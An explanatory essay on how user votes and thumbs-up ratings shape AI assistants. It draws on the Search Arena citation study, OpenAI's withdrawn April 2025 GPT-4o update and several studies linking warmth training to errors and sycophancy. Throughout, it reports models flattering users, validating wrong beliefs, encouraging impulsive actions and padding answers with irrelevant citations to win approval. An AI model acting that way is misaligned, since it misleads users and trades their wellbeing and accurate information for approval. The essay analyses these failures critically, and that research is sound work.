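For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected over 24,000 conversations with web-searching AI models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, along with about 12,000 votes. People from 136 countries asked their own questions on a public website in the spring of 2025. Two models answered each question side by side, with their names hidden, and the user could vote for the better answer.

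To find out what won votes, Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. They then added features of the answers:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = s_A − s_B + β · d

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. d is normalised, so one unit of d is not one citation.

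For about 800 of the conversations, a language model classified each cited page as supporting, contradicting or being irrelevant to the claim beside it.

| Feature of the answer | β | Chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |

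(The last column follows from β when the two models are equally strong.)

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and may respond simply to the presence of a source. The trust experiments are consistent with this, since links raised trust even when they were wrong.

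Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, so it doesn't prove that adding an irrelevant citation would win more votes. People preferred longer answers, which usually make more claims and so have more citations of every kind. They describe adding the three citation counts to this analysis, but not length, so some of the 0.273 may be a preference for length. The "irrelevant" label was also broad. It covered pages on a related subject and claims that went slightly beyond the source, which a reader could easily take for support.

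Some preferences were sensible. Users tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia (β = −0.071), partly because they were asking about recent events. In one case, a user asking about sports news chose an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages over one based on Wikipedia. The number of citations mattered most when people asked for analysis and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. One possible reason is that users can test a suggested fix themselves but can't test an analysis of nuclear energy in the same way.

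Votes were also only weakly related to accuracy on simple facts. Miroyan and colleagues gave ten of the models 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Share of votes won in Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Pro, high search setting | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o search, high search setting | 89.4% | 34.8% |
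| GPT-4o mini search | 91.2% | 29.3% |

GPT-4o mini was about as accurate as Gemini but won less than half as many votes. Voters may still have had good reason to prefer Gemini. All ten models scored between 89% and 93%, so they differed little in accuracy on simple facts, and only about a fifth of the questions people asked in Search Arena were simple lookups. Gemini may have given much better analyses. But a company that looked only at the votes would not know how much of Gemini's lead came from presentation rather than better content.

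In a summary for the platform's own website, King, Miroyan and Wu wrote that more citations make a model more likely to win, even if users don't click the links, and that transparency earns trust. They left out the result about irrelevant citations. A developer who read only this summary could reasonably decide to add more citations without checking them more carefully.

Developers could easily turn such votes into a training signal. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that other researchers use their data to train reward models, possibly combined with objective measures of quality. Without those measures, a reward model could learn to count citations, as Naboulsi's small preference model did. The Search Arena work does not show that OpenAI, Google or Perplexity trained a model this way.

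### The GPT-4o update

There is better evidence that user approval can change an assistant's personality, because OpenAI has described a case of its own. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

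OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

A new signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose, for example, that a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one.

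| Answer | Score on existing signals | Score on thumbs | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

When thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry more than a third of the weight, training favours the flattering answer over the candid one, even though the existing signals still score the candid answer higher. At a weight of 20%, training favours the candid answer.

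OpenAI believes something like this happened. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. Its account therefore supports thumbs data as one likely cause of the flattery, but doesn't show how much of it the data produced.

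Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried the new model on a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by giving them to different people. The results were good on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

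OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a post on its community forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading an answer, so it misses problems the user may discover months later, such as flaws in a business plan the answer praised.

### What newspapers reported about the decision

The New York Times gave a fuller account in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model before its release, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

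OpenAI said that users liked the model, while the newspaper reported that they returned to it more. Both could be true, because OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things. The difference matters, since people may return to an assistant because they find it useful or because they have become attached to it.

The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the same report, describes emails that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving that March. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder adds that the newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and that three of them died. These cases show how serious the harm might be, but not how often it occurs or how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

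These outlets all draw on one investigation, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The New York Times has also been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023. Still, OpenAI itself has confirmed the central point, that favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts.

### Training a model to be warmer

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to isolate one of them, warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer, with more empathy and informal language but the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models.

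The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. (The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which are well above these averages.)

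The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks to see whether something other than warmth could explain the errors.

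- **General ability:** the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length:** the warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for this reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Cold training:** three of the models received the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
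- **Prompting:** telling three of the models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, but by less and not as consistently.

The cold-training check is the most important, because it suggests the warm style, not the extra training, caused the damage. But the cold replies were also more concise and direct than ordinary ones, which could have helped the models give clear answers. Comparing warm and cold training doesn't show what training on ordinary replies would have done.

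### A challenge to the warmth result

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They rebuilt the dataset at a larger scale (15,870 conversations) and trained one copy of each of three small models on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. Both copies usually did worse than the model did before this training. The table shows how many points higher or lower the warm copy scored than the other copy on test sets from the four sources that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

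| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | +8 | +2 | +15 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −4 | −4 | +9 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Only four of these twelve figures are negative, but most would be if warmth itself caused most of the errors. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

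That conclusion is probably too strong. The original replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, and a better model may have improved them in other ways while making them warmer, which would hide some of the harm from warmth. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, so their models may have changed more from the originals regardless of tone. Their eleven main test sets don't include sad users who state false beliefs, a case where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest effects.

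Another of their experiments suggests that warmth does make models less honest. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the task, with firm replies to users who wanted agreement and warm ones to users who needed emotional support. Most scores changed little, but on the honesty test the three models trained on the warm version scored 23, 9 and 13 points below the originals. All three did better when trained on the varied version, although two still scored below the originals.

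A model can therefore probably be friendly without losing much accuracy, if its training shows it when to be firm. Training it to be warm in every situation seems riskier. It is still unclear how much of the damage Ibrahim and colleagues measured came from warmth itself, and neither study tested a current commercial assistant as its maker trained it.

### Why agreement wins approval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an assistant that takes their side. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model for eight rounds. The model affirmed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. Two further experiments, with about 1,600 people in total, used written scenarios.

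People rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the scenario experiments, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the affirming model and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. But people who discussed their own conflict with the affirming model became about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some called the model objective or honest when it had only repeated their view.

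One of the scenario experiments also varied the tone. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on quality ratings or on whether people wanted to return. People liked being told that they were right. If that is generally true, a company might gain little approval by making its assistant sound warmer unless the assistant also agrees with people more, as the warmer models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did.

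The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as mild approval. The results therefore don't show whether a company would gain by making an ordinary assistant more flattering.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

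Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, got a different result by comparing GPT-5.4 mini without a persona to versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly pushed back. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without a persona 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

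Participants in two studies (200 and 198 people) discussed political questions with an AI assistant or received its feedback on an email. They found the objective version of the assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test.

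These results suggest that a company would gain little approval by adding flattery but might lose some by removing existing flattery. That would help explain why sycophancy persists even if nobody wants more of it. However, each study had only about 50 people per persona, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest benefit from flattery. Participants discussed matters of opinion and their own writing, and never saw the questions that measured accuracy. Their ratings therefore show that people disliked being challenged, but don't show that they disliked correct facts.

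### Growth, subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI has strong financial reasons to care about users' approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the company predicted nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT for 2025. Part of that revenue comes from subscriptions, so OpenAI needs people to keep using and paying for ChatGPT.

According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Gizmodo, also drawing on the New York Times investigation, describes an internal "code orange" in October 2025. Executives said that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it would let its chatbots have more "personality".

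In December, Altman declared a "code red" because competition was getting stronger. Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that Altman wanted urgent improvements in personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could handle. Turley said his team wanted ChatGPT to feel "more intuitive and personal".

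Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the rate of subscriber loss remained a problem.

These reports document targets and priorities. They don't show that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flattering, and the company reversed the April update within days. More likely, people under pressure to increase usage chose the version that increased it, without a good way to measure why it did. A student who comes back because the explanations are good and someone who comes back for reassurance count the same in a return rate.

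Advertising could strengthen the incentive to prolong conversations, because each exchange is another chance to show an ad. It could also influence which products and sources an assistant recommends. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI delayed its advertising plans as part of the code red to concentrate on its core product. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States early in 2026 and said the ads would not influence answers.

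### Choosing a personality

Offering a choice of personalities is one response to disagreements about tone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, argued that one default could not suit all 500 million weekly users. ChatGPT has since let users choose from several personalities.

Whether a warm persona affects accuracy depends on the model and the instructions. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer, its score on trivia questions fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it scored higher on trivia than with any other prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction to be warm everywhere raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved the medical reasoning score. They did not test ChatGPT's personality settings, so these results are a reason to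 test those settings but do not estimate their effect on accuracy.

Some users strongly prefer a particular personality. OpenAI had already kept GPT-4o available once after users protested. When the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, people objected again, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, by its estimate about 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. OpenAI therefore doesn't always follow its most vocal users, though it lost little by refusing such a small group.

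### Links and publishers

Publishers can earn advertising or subscription revenue when readers follow links to their sites. OpenAI has paid publishers including News Corp, Axel Springer and the Financial Times to use their work. The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging in part that their products repeated recommendations from Wirecutter, the newspaper's product review site, without the links that earn it a commission.

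The interests of publishers and AI companies only partly overlap. Both benefit when an answer names a respected newspaper, since the newspaper gets credit and the answer looks more reliable. But the publisher also wants readers to click through to its site, which few users of Google's AI Overviews do. An AI company that wants people to keep using its product has less reason to encourage them to leave.

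A visible link that few people follow could therefore suit an AI company, though this is inferred from the incentives and is not a documented strategy. OpenAI requires developers to show prominent, clickable citations, as one would expect from a company that wanted people to use them. Licensing deals don't settle the matter either, since an assistant may link to a copy on another site even when the publisher is paid for its articles.

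### What the makers say

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help people reach their goals. The company also pays attention to whether users return, she said, because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful. In an August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do.

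This is a reasonable goal, and return visits are some evidence of usefulness. But Cheng and colleagues found that people also wanted to return to a model that wrongly took their side. A company that relies on return rates needs a second measure, such as whether the advice was correct, to tell whether people return because the model is useful or because it sides with them.

OpenAI's Model Spec has explicitly discouraged sycophancy since before the April 2025 update, but the company had no release test to enforce that rule. After withdrawing the update, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. These changes would directly address what went wrong, but outsiders can't easily verify them because the public never sees blocked releases.

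Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train Claude, takes a similar position. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is engaging. People return to such a person because they gain something from it, not because they feel compelled to. The constitution also says Claude should not flatter users or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. But it describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, so Anthropic has to balance similar pressures.

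Written policies show how a company intends its models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that on average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When an online community had agreed that a person was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time. The tested models predate the constitution and OpenAI's current models, so these figures don't show whether the newer policies have worked.

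### Where accuracy pays

Companies can also make money from accuracy, particularly when customers can tell that an answer is wrong. Software developers find out quickly if code doesn't run. A law firm that submits an invented case may face a penalty and will probably blame the product. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers. Bloomberg didn't attribute Anthropic's gains to greater accuracy, but customers in both markets can check answers and have reason to do so.

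Ordinary users sometimes reward better information too. Miroyan and colleagues put two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, into a general chat arena and hid the citations so they could not influence the votes. Overall the two did about equally well, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the other and 245 ties. But on factual questions people preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). Its answers tended to contain more exact dates, names and figures, which may have made them more useful or only made them seem better informed.
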